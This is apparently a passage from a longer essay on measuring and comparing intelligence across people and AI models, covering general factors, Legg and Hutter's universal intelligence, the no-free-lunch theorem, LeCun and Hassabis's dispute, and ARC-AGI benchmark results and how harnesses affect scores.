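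Whether a model appears to be ahead of people or behind them can depend on the format of the test. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and gave versions of them to small groups of people. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the pattern in a grid and chooses the missing piece. In an earlier study, people got about 81 per cent of the picture version right. On a version that replaced the pictures with strings of characters, nine people averaged 43 per cent and GPT-5 scored 54 per cent. As a group, the models did better with text than with pictures.

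In another test, the participant opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that cannot contain one. People found it hard to remember which boxes they had opened, and their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models had this record throughout, but several still did very badly on the harder picture version because they failed to use the information they had. Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which parts of the tests were hardest for each model and for people. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people in this respect about as closely as people resembled each other. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was close to zero or negative.

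These human averages are rough because each group had only nine to eleven people. The two models that resembled people were also among the strongest, so the mismatch might shrink as models improve. But for most models in the study, tests that were hard for people were not reliably hard for the model, and a shared scale of ability depends on similar tests being hard for both.

### Two general factors do not make one scale

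Suppose that three people and three models take two tests, neither of which has a maximum mark.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 20 | 60 |
| Person 2 | 30 | 70 |
| Person 3 | 40 | 80 |
| Model 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 30 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 40 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the people and also among the models, so a single factor accounts for all the variation within each group. Person 3 is the best of the people and Model 3 is the best of the models, whatever weights we choose. But we can't use either factor to decide whether Model 3 is smarter than Person 3. They tie at 60 with equal weights, and the model is ahead if test 1 counts for more but behind if test 2 does. Putting all six in one group doesn't help, because the correlation between the tests is then −0.71.

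If every model's mark on test 2 rose by 70 points, every model would beat every person on both tests, so each model would dominate each person. The correlations and factor scores within each group would stay the same, because extracting a factor begins by subtracting the group's own average. A score of 0 means an average person in one group and an average model in the other, and the calculation discards the difference between those averages. Researchers have also reported a general factor in mice, but nobody would use it to compare a mouse with a person.

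The general factor among models therefore answers only part of the objection that intelligence is not one quantity. It gives a good reason to call one model more capable than another without much argument over how to weight the tests. To compare people with models, researchers would first have to show that the tests work the same way for both, so that a person and a model with the same overall ability have the same chance of success on each question. The results from Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that most models of 2025 would have failed this condition.

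In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring how widely and reliably a model succeeds instead of searching for an underlying intelligence. They point out that an average across tasks is not enough, because two models might both solve 80 per cent of a set of problems while one fails only on the hardest fifth and the other fails on easy and hard problems alike. They count the first as more general because its successes stop at a predictable level of difficulty. They measure difficulty by the resources a task requires, which can be very different for a person and a language model, as when each has to recite a long list of digits backwards.

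## Universal intelligence: one number for every possible agent

Tests designed for people may measure something different in machines, so some researchers have tried to define intelligence without reference to people. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter turned this definition into a formula that gives every possible agent one number, whether it acts at random or reasons perfectly. Kelly and others say that no such single scale can exist.

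### How the measure works

An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions and sends it observations and rewards. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment can give rewards for anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

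The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is its universal intelligence. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could describe, including those with random elements such as coin tosses. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment in some fixed programming language.

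The term 2^(−K) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit in the environment's program halves the weight, so 10 extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. 58 would be wrong on an IQ test, so such tests already reward a preference for simplicity.

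By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all the others. A basic program that records which actions led to rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI weights every environment it might be in by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score. They thought people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

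The formula measures only results. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that thinks for a century before each action scores the same as one that takes the same actions at once. An enormous table of ready-made answers would score the same as a clever program that gave those answers. Legg and Hutter defended this by imagining a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. They argued that nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

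### Why nobody can calculate it

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because no method can find K for every environment. To show that a program is the shortest, we would have to show that no shorter one does the same job. Some of the shorter programs may run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. So we can often find a short program for an environment, but we usually can't rule out a shorter one. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value without ever reaching it.

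Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although they can only check for particular ones. Similarly, researchers could estimate universal intelligence by generating programs at random, testing an agent in the environments those programs describe, and weighting each result by the program's length. This defence is reasonable, but it only helps if the quantity they are estimating is well defined.

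### The ranking depends on the programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose there are only two environments, with K = 3 and K = 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

| | Reward in environment 1 (K = 3) | Reward in environment 2 (K = 5) | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Agent B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.041 |

Agent A scores much higher. But in another language, the first environment might take 5 bits to describe and the second only 3. Agent B would then score 0.116 and Agent A 0.041, although both behave as before.

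Mathematicians have proved that changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. An extra 100 bits hardly matters to the length of a million-bit program, but it can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of language can reverse the ranking almost completely. Their proof uses a trap for AIXI, an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward. We can define a language in which every program describes this trap unless it begins with seven zeros, in which case the computer ignores the zeros and runs the rest as an ordinary program. A program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses then describes the trap with probability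 127/128. Leike and Hutter allow such probabilities as weights, so AIXI scores at most 1/128, and an agent that does anything else first scores at least 127/128. They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some language brings its score as close as we like to the maximum.

Another of their theorems shows that dominance fails here too, because no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. Two agents that behave differently must choose different actions after some shared history. One environment reproduces that history and then gives the first agent the maximum reward forever and the second nothing, while another environment does the reverse. Dominance can rank agents only if the list of tasks leaves out such environments.

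Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that a different language could change the ranking. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the languages were simple, but did not prove it. Leike and Hutter call the languages in their own proofs unnatural and would like to exclude them, but it is difficult to say what makes a language natural. Markus Müller tried to define this by how easily different machines can simulate each other, but proved that this method does not give an answer. We could instead accept only languages with short translations to and from some standard language, but somebody would have to choose the standard.

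These results show that an agent's exact score is partly a matter of convention, but not that switching between ordinary languages would change which of two real agents ranks as more intelligent. Nobody would choose a language designed to trap AIXI, and in any language people actually use, a good learner probably scores higher than a program that does nothing. Weighted averages of test scores also depend partly on convention, because someone has to choose the weights, but ordinary choices may still produce the same ranking.

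### Is there a way to avoid weights?

Dominitz and Manski object to the preference for simplicity itself. They know of no good reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real, since the universe contains both simple and complex things. The preference also gives little weight to most things people care about. A task that needs a program 1,000 bits longer than another task does counts about 10^301 times less, so perfect skill as a doctor or a lawyer would barely affect an agent's score. Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent able to learn medicine from scratch would also do well in many simpler environments.

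Decision theory has methods that don't need weights, but they don't help here. One is to judge each agent by its worst result, which is 0 for every agent because some environments never give any reward. Another is to compare agents by their maximum regret, where regret is how far an agent's reward falls short of the best possible in the same environment. But for any agent that follows a fixed rule, there is a trap like the one for AIXI, so all such agents have the same maximum regret.

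*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) instead proposes an election in which each environment votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it, regardless of the size of the difference. This can't work with a finite number of environments, because a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that any voting rule that meets a few reasonable conditions would then let one voter decide everything. A single environment would be a very poor judge of intelligence, because for any agent, another that ignores everything it observes can earn the same reward there by performing the same actions from a fixed list.

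With infinitely many voters, some voting rules don't give one voter all the power. Alexander proved that these rules never rank agents in a circle, unlike the results between KataGo, its attacker and human players. Mathematicians can prove that such rules exist but cannot write one down. No finite set of environments can decide the result under any of these rules, so no amount of testing could show which agent is ahead. If two agents each do better than the other in infinitely many environments, which one is ahead depends on the rule chosen. Alexander's method therefore replaces the choice of weights with an equally arbitrary choice of voting rule.

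### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

Some critics argue that no agent can be good at everything, and cite a theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready. Their 1997 paper *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* proves that any two methods of searching a finite set for the best option do equally well on average over all possible problems. The theorem assumes that every problem counts equally and that neither method checks the same option twice.

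Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. Anna always opens boxes 1 and 2. Ben opens box 1, then opens box 2 if he found a prize or box 3 if he didn't. Each of them finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements. Seeing what was in box 1 didn't help Ben, because across all eight arrangements it gives no information about the other two boxes.

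Now suppose that boxes 1 and 2 always match, which leaves four arrangements. Anna finds a prize in two of them and Ben in three. Ben's method is better here because the boxes follow this pattern, and it would be worse than Anna's if boxes 1 and 3 always matched instead.

The theorem therefore has very little bearing on the real world, which is full of patterns. If all possible problems counted equally, no one could learn anything from experience, and an expert would do no better on average than someone guessing at random. But the theorem does show that every successful learner relies on some assumption about the problems it will meet. Legg and Hutter say the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they weight simple environments more heavily. An agent that looks for simple patterns can then do better than others on average.

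### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers disagreed in public about whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that the idea makes no sense. In his view, people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said people are bad at chess because they can't remember enough positions to search well.

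Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any practical system has to specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. But he argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data, and that brains and current AI models are approximately such systems. Although people play chess imperfectly, he found it impressive that they had invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

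In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that people are not general in either sense. They argue that even if a brain could compute anything in principle, its limited memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people don't notice this because they can't see their own blind spots. On this view, even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

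The fraction is certainly tiny, but it would be tiny for any machine too. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer from 100 yes-or-no facts has to cover 2^100 combinations of facts, so there are 2^(2^100) possible rules. Almost all of these are lists of about 10^30 answers with no pattern, which no brain or present-day computer could store. People can learn a very wide range of useful or interesting tasks, and that range is a better measure of how general they are than this fraction.

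Hassabis's argument also has a weakness. An old home computer could run any program given enough time and memory, but nobody would say that it can learn anything, because someone has to supply the program. A learner has to find the program for itself from limited data, and being able to run every program doesn't give it a way to do this. The generality of the human mind must come from something more than universal computation.

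LeCun and Hassabis disagree partly about what "general" means. LeCun could accept that people learn a wide range of tasks, and Hassabis accepts that they have limits. Neither view makes it meaningless to call a machine smarter than people. LeCun's chess example relies on that comparison, since people are bad at chess only compared with machines that play better.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

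Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as the ability to adapt to "exceed humans at any task humans can do" and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills, which makes their proposal similar to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning.

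They say a good definition must set an achievable goal, be consistent, and provide a way to measure progress. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable because, they argue, a system with finite resources can't do well in all computable environments. This would be a good objection to a demand that machines succeed everywhere, but Legg and Hutter proposed a measure, which can be used to compare agents even if none of them does well in every environment.

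Their case for specialisation is that a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably be worse at each than a specialist. Like Kelly's argument about tradeoffs, this works best for systems with the same resources. They add that a large system can avoid the problem by sending each task to a specialised part of itself, as some AI models already do. But a system with enough specialised parts would behave much like the general intelligence they say we should stop pursuing.

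The new definition also doesn't say how to weight tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues count only tasks that have utility, so that a system needn't learn infinitely many pointless ones. They admit that they haven't defined utility precisely, and leave others to debate whether it should mean economic value, social agreement or something else. They say their argument doesn't depend on the answer, but the answer matters for comparing systems. If one system learns protein folding faster and another learns laundry faster, somebody has to decide how much each task counts.

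A system that could learn to beat people at everything they do would still be superhuman whatever the weights were. This definition is stricter than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which allows a few tasks where people still do better, but it is also looser because the system only has to be able to learn the tasks. So although LeCun rejects the idea of general intelligence, the goal he and his colleagues propose is quite close to what other writers call superintelligence.

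### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Hassabis. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, a machine could be faster than people and have a larger memory, but it could not have a higher kind of intelligence.

Deutsch's argument starts from his 1985 proposal that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, though some systems would require a quantum computer. If so, no machine could perform a kind of computation that is beyond all universal computers. People can follow any program step by step if they have enough time and paper, and they can build computers to do it for them. Deutsch makes a similar claim about understanding. People create explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, and he sees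 no reason why this process should stop at some level. He thinks that saying part of the world will always be beyond human explanation is much like saying it is supernatural.

This argument is less secure where it moves from computing to explaining. Someone can follow a program by hand without knowing what it does. Deutsch may be right that people could eventually come up with any explanation, but that doesn't follow from their ability to carry out any computation.

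Even if people are universal explainers, the best reply is that a machine could be better at guessing. Suppose that a discovery depends on 100 yes-or-no choices, and that a scientist finds out only at the end whether all of them were right. A scientist who gets each choice right 90 per cent of the time will need about 38,000 attempts on average, while one who gets each right 95 per cent of the time will need about 169. The first scientist would have to work about 223 times as fast to keep up, or about 50,000 times as fast if the discovery took 200 choices. So no fixed increase in speed is equivalent to better judgement, and a larger memory wouldn't necessarily improve judgement either.

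A supporter of Deutsch could answer that good judgement is a kind of knowledge, so people could learn it from the machine. To some extent they probably could, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's chess. But learning takes time, and the machine could make further discoveries in the meantime. So even if Deutsch is right that people could eventually understand whatever a machine discovers, his argument doesn't limit how far ahead the machine could be at any particular moment.

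### An argument that general intelligence is impossible for machines

The mathematician and doctor Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think machines will never reach general intelligence. They first made this argument in a 2022 book, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restated it in October. A computer can only run mathematical models, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the body and brain in their surroundings, and that nobody can adequately model such a system. They don't claim that the mind is more than physical.

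Landgrebe and Smith's main technical idea is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one individual over a long time matches the average over many individuals. They illustrate the opposite with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average gain is 5 per cent per round. But a typical player has about as many wins as losses, and a win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the average holding is about 131 times the original stake, because a few players have won enormous amounts, while a typical player has about half a per cent of the stake left. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its environment are also non-ergodic. If they are right, past data will never be a fair sample of the future, and machine learning has no guarantee of working.

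They answer three objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, so it could in principle approximate intelligent behaviour. They reply that this theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, and that it covers only fixed functions with a limited range of inputs. The second is that, by Deutsch's principle, a universal computer can simulate any physical system, including a brain. They point out that the principle is unproven and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure.

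The third objection is that AI models keep scoring better on benchmarks. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the scores are unreliable, partly because models have often seen the questions in training. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from a well-known programming benchmark, which found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. But some of these flaws made the test reject correct solutions, which would make models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks don't prove their case, and that models have improved on tests designed to keep the answers out of their training data.

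Landgrebe and Smith's replies to the first two objections are sound but limited. Neither theorem shows that anyone will build a general intelligence. But their own argument also assumes that a machine could become intelligent only if somebody had an adequate model of human intelligence. Evolution produced human brains without any model, and AlphaZero plays better than grandmasters without needing a model of how they think. Landgrebe and Smith count a trained network as a model too, but then their claim that no such model could ever be adequate is the point in dispute.

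People also have only the past to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. If a physical brain can do this, they need to explain why no artificial system could. The difficulty of describing the brain mathematically doesn't explain it.

They predict that models will fail on token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is false, since the Othello network predicted legal moves in games with an opening it had never seen. But the rules of Othello never change, so a fairer test of their view would be whether machines can cope when the rules of their environment change in ways nobody prepared them for.

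## The ARC-AGI tests: intelligence as efficient learning

The ARC-AGI tests give machines problems whose rules they have never met. The series began in 2019 with *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by François Chollet, then an engineer at Google. He argued that AI researchers, who compared machines with people by their skill at tasks such as board games, should instead compare how efficiently they learn something new.

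### How developers can buy skill

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A strong human player's skill is therefore good evidence of a general ability to learn. The same reasoning fails for a chess program, because its developers can write knowledge of the game into it or have it practise on millions of games. Chollet argued that with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a program as much skill as they like. The program's skill is then poor evidence of how it would do at anything else.

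Chollet also uses his definition of intelligence as efficient learning to answer a common complaint that critics decide a machine wasn't really thinking whenever it does something clever. He thinks the critics have a point, because the intelligence that produced a chess program was mostly that of the researchers who built it.

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. In simplified form, the efficiency of a learner who reaches a given level of skill at a task is

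efficiency = difficulty of generalising/(prior knowledge + experience)

The top line measures how far the task goes beyond what the learner has already met. A student who memorises the answers to 50 questions and is then tested on the same 50 gets no credit for full marks, because the test required no generalisation.

Imagine two learners who reach the same score on equally difficult tasks, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. If neither knew anything beforehand, the first is 1,000 times as efficient. But if the first began with knowledge worth 9,990 examples, the two are equally efficient. So we can't compare learners by counting examples unless we also know what they already knew.

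The full formula averages over many tasks and weights each by how much somebody values skill at it, so the problem of choosing weights remains. It also measures knowledge, experience and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs. Like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, it therefore cannot be calculated exactly.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. That seems right, since a patient choosing a surgeon wants skill, however many operations it took to acquire. But Chollet's definition is more useful for predicting how someone will cope with a job nobody has done before.

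### From puzzles to games

Since nobody can use the formula directly, Chollet designed a test intended to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly constant. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

In a typical puzzle, the first grid of the first pair might show a small red shape on the left, a medium blue one in the middle and a large green one on the right, while the second grid shows only the green one. A solver must see the coloured cells as three shapes and notice that two have disappeared. The rule could be to keep the green shape, the one on the right or the largest. In the second pair, a large red shape on the left remains and a small green one on the right disappears, so only "keep the largest" still fits.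 The solver then draws the answer for the new grid and must get every cell right.

The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood, such as the ideas that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. Each puzzle has its own rule and gives only a few examples of it, so memorising old answers should not help.

The test now has three versions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Puzzles in the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, take people about 30 seconds on average. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine several steps or rules and take about five minutes.

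ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses games instead. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click cells, but gets no instructions or stated goal. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a container and another pours paint, and that the aim is to copy a picture in the corner. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games and 110 that the foundation keeps private.

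### How well people do

ARC Prize says people can solve 100 per cent of its tests, but this is a claim about people as a group. Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University gave ARC-AGI-1 to 1,729 people and reported in 2024 an average score of 64 per cent on the harder of its two public sets. More than 400 people tried ARC-AGI-2, and their average score was about 60 per cent, although every puzzle was solved by at least two of them.

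For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation paid 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try candidate games, with ten people on each. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first attempt. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

The foundation then scores a machine on each level by comparing its number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions/machine actions)²

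The baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. A machine that needs twice as many actions scores 25 per cent on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. A machine can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline on a level, but its score for a game cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Players who gave up don't affect the baseline, so it is better than a typical player's performance. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the results for the earlier versions also show a large gap between the group's performance and that of its average member. "Humans" is as ambiguous here as it was in Bostrom's definition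 of superintelligence.

### Machine results

Machines took five years to make much progress on ARC-AGI-1. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most approaches stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. Models that reason at length before answering then appeared, and the best now score 98.5 per cent.

ARC-AGI-2 stayed hard for AI models for little more than a year. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3 per cent in May 2025. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent, according to ARC Prize's table of results. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 per cent in November.

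Every model at first scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports what went wrong. After six moves in the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified what both keys did, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The harness shows the model each new grid, passes the model's action to the game and controls how much of the earlier turns the model can still see. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The provider adapter instead uses the developer's own system to preserve the model's reasoning between turns and summarise long sessions. The scores below are for private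 games.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models are less certain than the rest because they come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small news site. ARC Prize's table doesn't name the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7 per cent, but it must be the adapter if Faisal's figure is right.

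With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they eventually won, and it acknowledges that this was wrong for the best models. However, the comparison is with ordinary players, so it does not show that Astra is superhuman at these games.

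### Where the agent ends and its tools begin

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next unless the software sends it again. When ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, its testing software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its past moves and brief notes. In long games, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI repeated the test on the public games but preserved the reasoning and summarised old material. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

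Astra's results show the same effect more strongly. The technology site TNW notes in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness at maximum effort.

The adapter contains no information about the games and preserves Astra's own earlier thinking, which is a reason to credit the result to Astra rather than to the adapter. The people in San Francisco also kept their memories between moves. If a test made them forget their reasoning after every move and rely on notes, many would do much worse, and few of us would say their scores showed their true ability.

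Other harnesses supply far more. To show how easily software can inflate a score, the foundation released one that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. Researchers at Duke University built another after studying three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. The paper reports about 99 per cent with two Claude models, but ARC Prize has not verified this, and the public games are easier than the private ones.

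Chollet's own rule is sensible. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not software that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. In the terms of his 2019 paper, the test is whether the harness brings in skill that somebody else acquired. By this standard, 99.9 per cent is the better estimate of how well Astra learns these games, while 62.7 per cent measures how well it does when it has to write down everything it will need later.

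ARC Prize still reports both, because a common harness is fairer for comparing companies, and it thinks a future general intelligence should manage with notes alone. The choice between them can change the ranking. In Faisal's figures, Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness, but slightly behind with the adapters.

The boundary is hardest to draw when a model makes its own tools. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra run code. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle fights and a third to predict where the guards would walk. The human testers had neither a computer nor a notepad, so the comparison with them was not fair. But Astra wrote these tools during the game, which makes them better evidence of its own ability than a harness researchers prepared in advance.

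### Why ARC Prize did not call it general intelligence

The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC Prize called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming that Astra had met this standard. It had warned at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove that a system had done so. The games are small, their rules never change and each has a definite way to win, whereas much of what people learn to do has none of these features. Success at the games also doesn't address Landgrebe and Smith's argument, which concerns situations where the past is a poor guide to the future.

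This can look like moving the goalposts, and the foundation openly calls the gap between AI and people a moving target. It designs its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Low initial scores are therefore partly due to how the designers choose the tasks, and are weak evidence that machines learn badly in general. Likewise, a high score on one version doesn't rule out that the designers could find other tasks where people are still ahead.

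Chollet suggested in 2024 that we will know general intelligence has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. This is close to requiring dominance over every task that ordinary people find easy, so a single exception would mean failure. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, may follow a different standard. According to Faisal, it is due in early 2027 and will require genuinely new ideas. Many people would find that hard too, so a machine could fail the test and still learn as well as most of us.

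### Do the tests still measure efficiency?

Chollet originally worried that developers could raise a model's skill simply by adding training data, and the foundation believes this has happened with its first two tests. Developers can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, repeating the process millions of times. The foundation's evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3, which correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta even though it was given the puzzle as a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. The model had evidently seen ARC puzzles before, but this doesn't show how much they helped.

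With specialised training, even a much smaller model can get a good score with little computation. In *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the technology company Cognizant reports training a model from scratch on ARC data alone, in about four hours on one chip. The model solved about 76 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. A person who had learned to solve unfamiliar puzzles would probably not do so much worse on the second test.

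The private games of ARC-AGI-3 give better protection because they are deliberately different from the public ones. A developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same format, and outsiders can't check whether any company has. Such a model would need few actions in a new game partly because it had already taken many in similar games.

Cost per task is another kind of efficiency, and the ARC-AGI-3 score leaves it out. A model loses no points for thinking longer between actions. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. People were much cheaper, although a fair figure for them would include failed attempts. Chollet's definition is about how much experience a learner needs, and his paper treats the use of computing, time and energy as separate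 matters. So a machine can learn more efficiently than people in his sense and still cost far more to run.

The hardest question is what to count as experience. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day will have taken in about 330 million by the age of thirty. A model trained on ten trillion words has processed about 30,000 times as many. But the person has also spent those years seeing and handling objects, with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. ARC-AGI-3 counts experience only from the first action in a game, which leaves out the model's training as well as the person's past experience and evolution.

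Suppose a person learns a game in 20 actions and a machine learns it in 10. Counting only those actions, the machine is twice as efficient. But if the person's earlier life was equivalent to a million actions of practice and the machine's training to a billion, the person is about 1,000 times as efficient once that practice is included. Nobody knows the real amounts of earlier practice, and they affect the comparison far more than the number of actions taken during the game.

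Chollet's formula partly answers this by counting only information that helps with the task. Evolution therefore counts for what it left in a newborn's brain, not for how long it took. A model's training likewise counts only so far as it helps, and some of it hurts performance. For example, GPT-5.5 mistook one of the new games for the arcade game *Breakout* and wasted its moves on the wrong rules. But nobody can calculate how much useful information a person or a model started with.

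Which experience to count also depends on why we are asking. A researcher comparing methods of learning should count a model's training, and by that measure people probably still learn from far less. An employer deciding who should do an unfamiliar job has no reason to count the training, because it is already finished. All copies of the model also share the same training, whereas each person has to grow up separately. If copies of the machine in the example played a billion different games between them, training equivalent to a billion actions would add only one action to the total for each game.

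## The AI models of 2026: above people on some tasks, below them on others

The best models now learn small puzzle games in fewer moves than ordinary people do, but their results vary much more across a wider range of work. This makes them a good test case for dominance, which requires doing at least as well as people on every task.

### Mathematics, office work and laundry

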